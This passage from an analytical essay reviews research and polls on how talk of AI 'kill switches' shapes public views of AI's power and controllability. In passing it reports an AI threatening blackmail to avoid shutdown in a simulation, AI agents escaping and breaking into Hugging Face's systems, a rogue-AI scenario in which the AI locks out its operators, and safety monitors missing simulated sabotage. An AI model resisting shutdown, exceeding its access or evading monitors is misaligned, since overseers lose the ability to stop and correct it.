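Perhaps any information about radiation raises concern, even if it doesn't mention precautions. Boehmert and colleagues cite an experiment in which people tended to become more concerned after reading a brochure about mobile phones, even when it contained only other information, such as technical facts. Wen, Yamaguchi-Sekino and colleagues (2026), in *Does Knowing More Relate to More Anxiety?*, analysed data from 1,940 people in Japan, about half of whom had visited a website about radio waves. The site covered measured exposure levels, basic physics, health evidence and safety guidelines. Visitors were more anxious afterwards, on average, than non-visitors, after the researchers allowed for changes in knowledge and in beliefs about exposure. However, the site reduced anxiety among people who had been extremely anxious to begin with.

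A mention of kill switches might likewise make AI seem dangerous just by bringing the subject to mind. But being reminded of a danger can't fully explain the results with phones. In Böhmert's pooled comparisons, people who read about radiation and precautions rated the danger slightly higher than people who read the same text without the precautions.

The texts with precautions were also longer, and people may take a longer message as a sign of a more serious problem. In the 2026 study, people spent about six and a half minutes on the survey with the basic text, eight with simple advice and nine with the fuller explanation, so length could have contributed to the higher ratings. Length poorly explains the first Innsbruck experiment, because the precaution added only one sentence, and the sentence about scientists' doubts also lengthened the text but had no effect.

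The effect may be confined to people who are not usually anxious. Böhmert's thesis includes an experiment with 298 Australian students in which precautions raised the perceived threat of phones mainly among women with low general anxiety. Their average rating rose from 1.96 to 2.53, which made them about as concerned as highly anxious women were without precautions. The rise among highly anxious women, from 2.31 to 2.62, could have been due to chance. Böhmert found this pattern only in part in two groups from the national survey, which totaled 560 people. Precautions again raised concern among less anxious women, but only when they rated the danger without precautions, and the difference between men and women did not reappear. Highly anxious people rated the danger *with* precautions lower after reading about them.

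Opposite reactions like these can cancel out in an average. In a Danish-led experiment that Böhmert summarises, about 35 per cent of people became more concerned after reading how to reduce their exposure, roughly half did not change their minds, and the rest became less concerned. Nobody has found a reliable way to predict who will react which way. The 2025 study tested whether precautions would have less effect on people who often think about phone radiation. In Germany, precautions had more effect on how worried these people felt, and in Greece, how often people thought about phone radiation made no difference.

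People can also believe that something is dangerous without being afraid of it. Among the 298 students, those who read about precautions were no more anxious afterwards than those who didn't. In the 2018 experiment, 137 people in Germany sat in front of a fake Wi-Fi antenna. Most believed at least once that they could feel its field, but those who had read about precautions did not report significantly more symptoms than the others. Some evidence suggests, however, that precautions affect what people plan to do. In one experiment, 54 per cent of people who read a booklet with precautions were inclined to change how they used their phones, compared with 35 per cent of those whose booklet had none.

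People can come to see something as more dangerous and at the same time become more willing to accept it. Wiedemann, Boerner and Claus (2018), in *How far is how far enough?*, asked 440 people about high-voltage power lines. Those who had read about precautions wanted the lines further from their homes, but were also less opposed to the idea that meeting the legal limit is a good enough reason to agree to a new line.

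### From mobile phones to AI

These experiments give critics of the term "kill switch" modest support for one part of their argument. They make it plausible that announcing a safety measure can change what listeners believe as well as what they might infer. But the researchers asked about danger, which is only one part of perceived power. They didn't ask whether reading about headsets made phones seem more advanced, so their research doesn't support the claim that talk of kill switches makes AI seem more intelligent.

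The most useful result for AI is probably that, in the German and Greek studies, simple advice made phones seem more dangerous for people who take no precautions, but not detectably more dangerous for those who do. If AI works the same way, hearing about a kill switch would make a model without one seem more dangerous, but would have little effect on how people see a model that has one. "This model needs a kill switch" would then worry people more than a statement that the model has one, because it suggests that the model has no switch now. Asking people only "How dangerous is AI?" would not reveal this difference, since some would imagine a model with a working switch and others a model without one.

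The effect could be larger for AI than for phones. A kill switch suggests an emergency, unlike advice to keep calls short. People can also follow phone advice themselves, whereas others decide whether to use an AI kill switch. Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues suggest that measures taken by institutions may raise perceived risk more than personal tips do, because they may leave people feeling at the mercy of others' decisions. They note that the older studies, which more often found an effect, tended to describe institutional measures such as stricter limits. No experiment here compared the two kinds of measure directly, so this remains a guess. Familiarity may also matter, since most people have used a mobile phone for years without noticing any harm and have had far less time to form a view of AI agents.

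There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. The participants read their texts attentively. In the German and Greek studies they could not move on for 30 seconds, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed a simple test of attention. A newspaper reader may see "kill switch" once in a headline and forget it. In 2004, fewer than a third of Britons surveyed recognised the recommendations in a government leaflet on mobile phones from four years earlier. The experiments also measured opinions within minutes, so they can't show whether any change lasts.

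The effect of mentioning a precaution also depends on what else the speaker says. Participants in the phone experiments typically read that the existing limits were adequate or that nobody had established any harm, so the precaution was the main hint of danger. People who call for AI kill switches usually describe the danger openly, and often mention an AI that has gone rogue or broken out of a test. A listener who has just heard about the break-in at Hugging Face doesn't need to infer from the words "kill switch" that AI agents can do damage. The phrase can change beliefs most when it appears on its own, such as in a list of product features or a headline with no details.

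People who see a danger as greater after hearing about a precaution are not necessarily mistaken. Böhmert could treat this added concern as a drawback of the advice about phones because no harm from phones had been established. But AI agents have already broken into another company's systems, so someone who becomes somewhat more concerned about them after hearing of a kill switch may judge the danger more accurately than before.

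## What experiments and polls show about AI audiences

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varied only the words "kill switch" or "off switch" in a text about AI and measured what readers believed. The evidence below therefore bears only indirectly on the critics' second premise, that the phrase makes readers think AI is more powerful.

The missing experiment would be easy to run. One group could read a news story about a model, and a second group could read the same story with an added sentence saying the model needs an emergency stop. A third group would read the second version with "kill switch" in place of "emergency stop". Everyone would rate the four parts of perceived power separately. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of calling for a way to stop the model, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the phrase "kill switch".

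Instead, researchers have reworded texts about AI in other ways, shown people warnings about it, and asked voters whether they want an off switch. These studies are more relevant than the experiments on mobile-phone radiation because they concern AI.

### Making AI sound more human

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* is the closest study to the missing experiment. Betty Li Hou and three colleagues tested the common complaint that anthropomorphic language (wording that gives human traits to a machine) misleads people about AI. Between January and May 2026, they used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit Americans with no training in computing or AI. They kept the 815 responses from people who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly.

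Each person answered questions about AI, read one of five packets of articles, and then answered more questions. Each packet was seven or eight pages long. Two covered large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two covered recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. For each subject, the researchers prepared one version with human-like wording and one without, keeping the substance the same. For example, one group read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and another read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The fifth packet, called Doomsday, contained warnings about AI.

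The questions covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of human workers, the value of safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. From the answers Hou and colleagues calculated 13 measures, and for each one a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF10 = p(data | there is an effect) / p(data | there is no effect)

If BF10 is 5, the data are five times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none. BF01 is the inverse, so a value above 1 favours no effect. The researchers adopted a scale on which a factor between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive, above 3 is moderate evidence and above 10 is strong evidence. A Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is no effect, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to find one.

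Human-like wording made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures (Bayes factors, BF01, between 3.8 and 9.2). It was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers. Inie and colleagues had earlier found that human-like wording didn't affect people's trust in an AI system either.

The measure closest to the kill switch debate is loss of control, and the result for it is less clear. For both technologies together, BF01 was 7.14, which is moderate evidence of no effect, but for language models alone it was only 1.94. People who read the human-like version about language models were about 0.12 points more inclined, on a five-point scale, to think humans may lose control than those who read the plain version. Critics would predict a difference in that direction, but it could easily be due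 to chance. For recommendation systems, the difference was half as large and in the opposite direction.

Bayes factors also depend on how large an effect the researchers expect. Hou and colleagues treated half a point as a typical effect on the five-point scales. When they halved that figure, the Bayes factor for no effect on loss of control fell from 4.88 to 2.58 for recommendation systems, which is inconclusive, and from 1.94 to 1.09 for language models, which hardly favours either hypothesis. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that human-like wording has large immediate effects, but it can't rule out small ones.

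Two older polls could suggest that wording matters more. In January 2023, Monmouth University described AI to respondents as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults a similar question that April, and 48 per cent expected more good than harm. Rethink Priorities suggested that Monmouth's description might have led people to imagine a hostile AI. But the polls also differed in dates, samples and answer options, so comparing them provides much weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigns people different wordings.

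How far the result for human-like wording applies to "kill switch" depends on what a writer changes. Replacing "emergency stop" with "kill switch" keeps the substance the same, as the rewording in this experiment did. If changing phrases throughout seven pages barely affects opinion, changing one phrase in a headline probably won't either. But if a writer adds a call for a kill switch to a story that had none, readers also learn that somebody thinks the model may have to be stopped in an emergency. The packet of warnings is a better guide to the effect of that kind of information.

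### What the warnings changed

The Doomsday packet combined three real publications: an overview of catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report by Anthropic on its own experiments. The excerpts compared AI with nuclear weapons and warned that AI systems might evade attempts to deactivate them. They also described a simulation in which an executive planned to shut down Anthropic's model Claude at 5 p.m., and Claude threatened to reveal his affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

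The 97 people who read this packet came to view AI's effect on society less favourably (BF10 = 147,324) and lost confidence in safety testing (BF10 = 36.87). The first Bayes factor indicates very strong evidence of a change, but the change was 0.40 points on a five-point scale. The result on loss of control was inconclusive (BF10 = 0.68).

Nobody read a neutral version of the same articles, so the main analysis compared this group's answers before and after reading. People might have changed their answers for other reasons, such as spending half an hour thinking about AI. The researchers assigned people to packets at random, so the other four groups provide a rough check. The table shows each group's average change. A negative number means less agreement that humans may lose control, less confidence in testing, or a less favourable view of AI's effect on society.

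| What people read | Humans may lose control | Confidence in safety testing | AI's effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plain wording | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Warnings | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

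On safety testing and social impact, readers of the warnings became more negative while the other groups became slightly more positive, so the warnings probably caused the negative shift.

The figures for loss of control are harder to interpret because the questions before and after reading were different. Beforehand, people rated fairly mild statements, such as that humans may become overly reliant on AI for important decisions, and afterwards they rated bolder ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI systems. Agreement fell in every group, probably because the later statements were harder to accept, but it fell least among those who had read the warnings. The warnings may therefore have made loss of control seem more likely, and the change of questions may have hidden most of the effect. Hou and colleagues did not test this comparison, and the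 gap between those who read the warnings and those who read the articles on language models is only 0.15 to 0.27 points.

In the same column, agreement fell about twice as far among people who had read about recommendation systems as among those who had read about language models, whichever wording they saw. This may be because it is hard to imagine being unable to turn off a list of suggested films. If so, a listener's reaction to "AI needs a kill switch" may depend heavily on which AI comes to mind.

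The researchers also looked for changes in how people write about AI. Before and after reading the warnings, participants described a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and a language model counted the human-like phrases they used. People used more of them after reading. The researchers call this "strong evidence" of an increase, but the Bayes factor was 2.671, which is weak evidence by the paper's own scale. The second picture was also different from the first, which could account for part of the increase. The result therefore gives little support to critics who fear that alarming texts teach people to talk about AI as if it were a person.

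Participants gave all these answers in a single session. The researchers accept that repeated exposure over months could have effects that one reading doesn't, and "kill switch", which politicians and headline writers repeat, could plausibly have such effects. The experiment also can't show which part of the warnings changed people's minds. It could have been the blackmail, the nuclear weapons or Hinton's regret.

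### Headlines about extinction

People are more likely to see "kill switch" in a headline than in an eight-page packet. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested headlines in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms, such as bias, or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

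The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, and ratings on it rose by 0.31 points. Relative to the length of the scale, that rise is only about half as large as those on the five-point scale, and it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

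This is the best evidence that a few lines of news can raise something close to perceived power. However, participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, which combines what AI can do with what it will do. Someone who gave a higher rating might have thought AI was more capable than before, or just as capable but more likely to go wrong. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after their first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact. Their second experiment also included a measure called "perceived power of AI", but the article gives no result for it.

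The headlines also described the catastrophe openly, whereas a mention of a kill switch may leave readers to infer it. The phrase's effect after one reading is therefore probably a quarter of a point at most.

Even people who had just read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, similarly found that existential risk had the least potential of any theme to mobilise them, while jobs and children had the most. Frightening language about AI evidently influences the public less than critics and campaigners sometimes assume.

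*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an experiment from 2021, gave a representative sample of Americans a sentence about either the benefits or the dangers of AI, in some cases with a picture. Support for developing AI was 59 per cent after the hopeful sentence and 55 per cent after the frightening one. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. Pictures may not affect people the way a phrase does, and the experiment measured support for AI rather than beliefs about its power. Still, the result counts somewhat against the idea that "kill switch" alarms people by reminding them of films.

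### A lecture and a real break-in

Longer exposure to arguments about AI risk can change people's estimates more, though mainly among newcomers. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a March 2026 Harvard event. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, partly with counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. The survey asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming companies develop it largely unimpeded.

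Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which overstates the shift. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 and 60–80 per cent, and the researchers used each range's midpoint, so the median could only move from one midpoint to another. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people did not change their answer.

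The study had no control group, and one of its two authors had given the talk. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about a book with that title, and its initial median of 50 per cent was ten times the figure AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. Some people may have raised their estimates because they felt the event called for it, even though their answers were anonymous.

Of the 15 audience members who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. These groups are too small to prove much, but the pattern fits the suggestion that calls for a kill switch affect people most when AI is unfamiliar to them. An hour of argument from a committed speaker raised the average estimate by six percentage points, so the phrase "kill switch" alone is unlikely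 to have as large an effect.

A real incident may persuade people whom warnings do not. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 that reacted to scripts in favour of AI safety rules. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second told the story of the break-in at Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified, and dangers that had seemed like scaremongering now seemed plausible.

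Engagious also changed other parts of the script and gives no figures, so the two rounds can be compared only loosely. Participants in the second round brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films, but the new script had mentioned science fiction and Hollywood. Both scripts also called for company kill switches, so if the phrase were enough to make catastrophe seem plausible, the first script should have done better with conservatives.

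### The 86 per cent who want an off switch

The best-known figure on public opinion about AI kill switches comes from a poll of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86 per cent "want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems", a figure politicians have since quoted. Six per cent disagreed and 9 per cent were unsure. Support was 88 per cent among Democrats and 83 per cent among Republicans.

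The full questionnaire, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), gives the statement people agreed with: "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." The words "kill switch" do not appear. Two other statements come before it in the list. One says that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI as it becomes more powerful, and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. The other says companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Anyone who read the statements in that order had just considered two reasons for wanting an off switch.

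The format also favours agreement, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads them, especially if they have no settled opinion, are in a hurry or want to be polite. Pollsters can reduce this acquiescence bias by asking people to choose between two opposing positions, or detect it by giving half of them the opposite statement, such as "The most powerful AI systems do not need a guaranteed off switch". The off-switch statement appeared in only one form, so nobody can tell how much of the 86 per cent is due to this bias.

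The poll's other questions give some idea of how much support other formats produce. The institute asked about government oversight of AI in eight ways, usually including an opposing argument or an alternative, and support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent.

| Question | Format | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch | Agree or disagree | 86% | 6% |
| Congress should address loss of control | Agree or disagree | 84% | 7% |
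| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it | Agree or disagree | 82% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | Choice of two | 78% | 8% |
| Focus on safety review, or on opportunity | Choice of two | 69% | 19% |
| Formal safety review, or light-touch oversight | Choice of two | 68% | 20% |
| Required review, or voluntary review | Choice of two | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led standards, or company-led ones | Choice of two | 62% | 24% |
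| Mandatory safety tests before release | Support or oppose, with arguments | 71% | 13% |
| A formal review process before release | Support or oppose, with arguments | 65% | 19% |
| Government testing for national-security risks | Support or oppose, with arguments | 59% | 23% |

Each of the three agree-or-disagree statements drew more support than any of the other eight questions. Acquiescence bias would produce that gap, but the proposals also differed, and people may prefer off switches to government reviews. The gap therefore doesn't measure the bias alone. The AI Policy Institute itself says the size of the majority for oversight "depends on the question".

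In another pair of questions, support for a local ban on new data centres depended on the alternative. The ban was preferred by 57 per cent when the other option was to allow data centres without any rules for AI, but by only 38 per cent when the other option was data centres with safety rules. The statement about the off switch included no alternative or drawbacks. A voter might think differently about a switch that could cut off services a hospital relies on, or one that a president could use against a company he disliked.

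The question also "did not specify a mechanism", as the institute acknowledges, so respondents had to decide for themselves what an off switch was. People who wanted quite different kinds of switch could all agree with the statement. The word "guaranteed" makes agreement easier still, because it assumes that the switch will work, and hardly anyone would object to a safety device that never fails and has no downsides.

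The sample is a smaller problem. The AI Policy Institute surveyed people who had signed up to answer online polls, and weighted their answers to match the electorate in gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. Weighting can't correct for every way these people differ from other voters, such as spending more time online, and the stated margin of error of 4.2 points doesn't cover those differences. But the differences would have to be very large to produce an 80-point lead for a view that only a minority of voters held.

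Who wrote the questions matters more. The institute describes its polling as independent and its questions as balanced, and to its credit it published all of them. But its report also argues that voters want binding rules for AI, and a statement that nearly everyone accepts helps that argument. YouGov had found that 58 to 61 per cent of Americans supported a pause on some AI research. In 2023, Rethink Priorities tried a more neutral version of the question, which added the views of technology leaders who opposed the pause and no longer mentioned that more than 1,000 had called for it. It found 51 per cent support. The wording may not account for the whole difference, since one of YouGov's versions had also included a statement of opposition and still found 60 per cent. In both polls, supporters far outnumbered opponents. A majority probably does support off switches too, but the figure of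 86 per cent could change with the wording.

### Wanting a switch without thinking AI powerful

Even a perfect measure of support for an off switch would not show how powerful people think AI is. One voter might want a switch because they think AI could escape human control and kill people. Another might think AI is unreliable software that companies have rushed into places where it doesn't belong, and want to turn it off when it breaks. A third might have no view of AI but distrust the companies that make it. All three would support an off switch, though the second thinks AI is fairly weak.

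The institute's own figures show that many supporters of an off switch were not especially worried about AI. In the same poll, 86 per cent of voters wanted an off switch and 56 per cent said they were more concerned than excited about AI, so at least 30 per cent wanted the switch without being more concerned than excited.

In the first round of focus groups run by Engagious, participants supported all six proposed measures, including a company kill switch, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Rethink Priorities similarly found in 2023 that about 70 per cent of Americans wanted a federal agency to regulate AI, but only 9 per cent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years. People who worried more about AI tended to favour regulation more, but the relationship was not robust. Rethink Priorities also warned that questions about such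 an unfamiliar subject may collect "pseudo-opinions" that people form on the spot when asked.

When nearly everyone agrees with a statement, we learn little about a person from their agreement. Suppose half of voters think AI is very powerful, and 92 per cent of them want an off switch, compared with 80 per cent of other voters. Overall support is then 86 per cent, as in the poll. About 53 per cent of supporters (0.46 divided by 0.86) think AI is very powerful, only slightly more than the 50 per cent among all voters. These proportions are invented, and the real ones could be further apart, but we can't work them out from the poll's headline figure.

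The statement also described the systems as "the most powerful", so respondents did not have to come up with that idea themselves. The phrase could mean only that these systems are more powerful than other AI systems, not that they are powerful by any broader standard. To find out what people believe about AI's power, a pollster would have to ask a separate question about it. To find out whether talk of a switch affects those beliefs, the pollster would have to ask half the respondents that question before mentioning a switch and half afterwards.

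The 86 per cent figure also doesn't measure how hard people think AI is to stop. Some may have agreed because they fear that nobody can turn off the most advanced systems today. Others may have assumed that an off switch is an ordinary part that engineers can fit to any machine, and that the danger will be over once the law requires one.

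## How the same phrase can reassure

Some critics say the phrase "kill switch" makes AI sound too easy to stop. Macleod writes in *Kill Switches. Killed* that kill switches have "offered us reassurance" for centuries, and that with advanced AI this comfort "may be slipping away". Axios writes, "There's no actual red button that can shut off AI." This criticism is compatible with the complaint that the phrase makes AI sound too powerful, because the phrase can make a listener think a system is both more capable and easier to stop.

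### Capability and control

The table shows the four combinations of high and low capability and control, with an invented sentence that would lead a listener to each.

| | Easy to stop | Hard to stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Can do a lot** | "This model can break into most company networks, but in last week's test its kill switch stopped every copy in 40 seconds." | "This model can break into most company networks, and it has copied itself to computers that its kill switch doesn't reach." |
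| **Can do little** | "The shop's chatbot can only tell you the opening hours, and the manager has a kill switch for it." | "This program can only copy itself and lock files, but it has no kill switch and is already on 200,000 computers." |

All four sentences mention a kill switch, so the phrase alone doesn't determine which combination a listener ends up with. Critics who find the phrase alarming think it moves people from the bottom row to the top, and those who find it too reassuring think it moves people from the right-hand column to the left, but it could do both at once.

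The listener's overall worry depends on the size of each change. Suppose they judge a model by the harm it would do if nobody stopped it, multiplied by the chance that nobody does. At first they put the harm at 10, on some scale, and the chance of stopping the model at 20 per cent, so the expected harm is 10 × 0.8 = 8. After hearing about a kill switch, they raise the harm to 15 and the chance of stopping the model to 80 per cent, so the expected harm falls to 15 × 0.2 = 3. They now think the model is more dangerous in itself but worry about it less. With the harm at 15, any chance of stopping the model above about 47 per cent would leave them less worried than before.

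The phrase leaves this listener less worried, but also makes them think the model could do more harm to people. A pollster who asked about only one of these would conclude that the phrase had reassured them or that it had alarmed them, depending on the question.

### "We'll always have something to stop them"

President Trump, for example, offered reassurance about AI in an interview with the British channel GB News, which Roll Call's *Bev Turner of GB News Interviews Donald Trump* (2026) dates to 2 September 2026. Raw Story's *'So striking': Trump's 'little robot' quip amid AI uproar alarms analyst* (2026) reports that he responded to the threat of AI going rogue by saying, "It's going to be fine," and went on to say, "We'll always have something to stop them, right? We'll have a little gear." By "gear" he seems to have meant a gadget. He did not use the words "kill switch" in the passage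 that news outlets quoted, but Axios took him to be hinting at kill switches.

Trump also compared worries about AI with earlier ones about new technology, the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва reported in *Президент США исключил вероятность восстания машин из-за развития ИИ* ("US president rules out a machine uprising"). He said people had feared that television would bankrupt the cinemas. That fear was about one business ruining another, not about whether people could turn a television off, so the comparison gives no reason to think that people can always stop AI.

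The following week, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". When reporters then asked Trump whether he worried that AI could cause human extinction, he said he did not, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). He worried instead that the United States might lose its lead over China. Axios quoted his remark about the gear in an article that opened with warnings from Anthropic researchers, which could make the remark look like a reply, though he made it before the warnings.

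Trump evidently thinks AI is powerful. He wants the United States to win the race to develop it, and he has urged the United Nations to call it "super intelligence". His position belongs in the top left of the table, where AI can do a lot but is easy to stop.

Nobody measured how the remark affected the public, but it didn't reassure everyone. The liberal commentator David Pakman told his audience that it would be funny if Trump were talking about a robot vacuum cleaner, but was frightening from a president discussing control of "potentially superhuman artificial intelligence". Pakman was alarmed because he thought Trump knew nothing about the subject. A promise that somebody can stop AI may reassure only people who trust the person making it.

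Vice President Vance had been less confident in 2025. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that when an interviewer asked whether the government could stop out-of-control AI, he answered "I don't know", because China might not pause if the United States did. He and Trump were discussing different powers. Trump could be right about the gadget and Vance still right to doubt that a pause would work, because stopping a robot does not stop a rival country from building another.

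Technology executives gave similar reassurances long before 2026. A column in Scientific American quotes Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, who responded to warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking by asking whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and "go about turning these computers off". The column also mentioned a concept for a "big red button" developed by Google's DeepMind, and argued that AI was advancing slowly enough for people to build in checks at each stage.

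The break-in at Hugging Face counts against both arguments. OpenAI overhauled its response system only after its agents had escaped. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, which suggests its monitoring at the time did not. Schmidt was right that people will turn off a computer once they see it doing serious harm, but they may notice the harm too late.

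### Could a kill switch cause the disaster?

The title of Bambauer and Nguyen's Washington Examiner article makes a stronger claim, that an AI kill switch "won't stop doomsday. It will cause it". The article opens with a scenario in which a rogue AI has disabled air traffic control across the United States while planes are in the air. The AI is now attacking the electricity grid and has changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people trying to stop it.

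This scenario supports the first half of the title. A switch that works through those servers would be useless to people who can't log in. Cutting the power might stop the AI, but it wouldn't restore air traffic control. For the second half to be true, the switch itself would have to do the damage, which it could do in three main ways.

An enemy could use a kill switch, a risk that Slashdot notes for chips that need a renewable licence. This is a serious objection to any switch that works remotely on many systems at once. It is a much weaker objection to a law that lets officials order a company to stop its own model, because an attacker would have to deceive people at the company to trigger a shutdown.

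A kill switch could also stop a model that hospitals, airports and banks all depend on. But a technical fault or a cyberattack could do the same without warning. The switch would add to a danger that their dependence had already created, and they would need backups with or without a switch.

Finally, a switch could make people careless. Suppose a company lets an AI agent handle a tenth of its work and can expect 10 units of losses from accidents. It then installs a kill switch that prevents half of those losses, and feels safe enough to give the agent half of its work. If losses rise in proportion to the agent's share of the work, the company can now expect to lose 10 × 5 × 0.5 = 25 units. With this switch, expected losses are higher than before if the company more than doubles the agent's share.

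People sometimes take more risks when they feel in control. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013), in *Misplaced Confidences*, found that giving people more control over the release of their personal information made them more willing to disclose sensitive details, and they point out that this can leave people more vulnerable. Companies may not behave like people filling in a questionnaire, because lawyers and insurers restrain them. But the most plausible way for a kill switch to contribute to a disaster without anyone misusing it is for companies to take more risks because the switch reassures them more than it should.

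### Whether visible control raises trust

In the best-known experiments on control and trust in algorithms, reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict how well school students had done in a mathematics test, and paid them more for accurate predictions. Participants could rely on their own judgement or on an algorithm, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. The share who chose the algorithm rose from 32 per cent when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged to 76 per cent when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

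In a second experiment, the researchers varied how much people could adjust the forecasts:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 71% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 68% |

People evidently wanted some control but didn't much mind how little. If they feel the same about kill switches, a switch that can do almost nothing could reassure them as much as one that works. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) mostly confirmed the effect of letting people adjust forecasts. They also found that people were more willing to use an algorithm when they could choose which type to train, but not when they could choose what information went into it. Giving people control over both the algorithm and its forecasts was no better than giving them either one alone.

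A control may reassure people even if it doesn't work. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues built a social media feed with settings that were supposed to change which posts appeared. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, even if the settings worked at random. On real social media, however, the researchers found that using the controls made little difference to satisfaction.

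People can also benefit from having a control they never use, and most owners of a kill switch would hope never to use it. In a 1969 experiment on stress, Glass, Singer and Friedman exposed people to bursts of loud noise. They gave some participants a button that would end the noise, but asked them not to press it unless they had to. Afterwards, these participants persisted longer with unsolvable puzzles than those who had heard the same noise without a button.

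Survey evidence shows that people want controls in driverless cars, but not that controls make them trust the cars. In a 2016 survey by Schoettle and Sivak, about 95 per cent of American drivers wanted completely self-driving cars to have a steering wheel and pedals, or some other way to take over. Some may have felt that these controls would make such a car safe, and others that no car without a driver is safe. A large emergency button might even make a passenger wonder how often people need it.

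These results seem to conflict with the experiments on mobile phones, in which precautions did not increase trust and sometimes raised concern. One likely reason is that people in the forecasting experiments already knew the algorithm made mistakes, so they learned nothing new about the danger from being able to correct it. For many people who read about phones, the precaution was the main sign that anything might be wrong. The studies also measured different things. Choosing to use a forecasting tool for a small payment isn't the same as believing it is safe, and a bad forecast in these experiments hurt nobody. None of the experiments involved a switch to stop an AI system that could harm other people.

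### What might decide between alarm and reassurance

A mention of a kill switch probably alarms or reassures people depending first on whether they think the switch exists. Saying that AI "needs" one, rather than "has" one, suggests that the protection is missing. Trump went further than "has" when he said "always", because he promised a way to stop even AI systems that don't exist yet.

It should also matter who holds the switch. In the forecasting experiments people controlled the algorithm themselves, but a company or a government would control the switch for a frontier model. Trump made this a matter of personal trust in mid-September, when he said the only guardrails needed were a smart president and the United States itself, according to Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026). His supporters might find that comforting but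 feel quite differently about a switch controlled by his successor.

Even a trusted person may be bad at overseeing an AI system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't provide the oversight expected of them, so the policies legitimize faulty systems. People may also hesitate to use a switch. In a 2018 experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, a small humanoid robot begged 43 people not to turn it off, and 13 of them left it on.

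Finally, people may be more willing to rely on a switch that somebody has tested, though a test can also reveal weaknesses. Salesforce says of its Agent Kill Switch that "The kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". Anthropic has published test results for its monitoring, which is meant to detect sabotage so that people can step in. Axios reports that the monitoring missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several unknown vulnerabilities, some of which have since been fixed. A customer who compared only these statements would probably feel safer with Salesforce, although Anthropic's figures reveal far more about what could go wrong.

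## How news reports have described switching AI off

Most people learn about attempts to stop AI systems from the news, often from a short report on a technical paper or speech that few readers will look up. If the report exaggerates, readers may overrate AI's power even if the phrase "kill switch" has little effect by itself. Six stories from between 2016 and 2025 show how this can happen.

### Google's "big red button"

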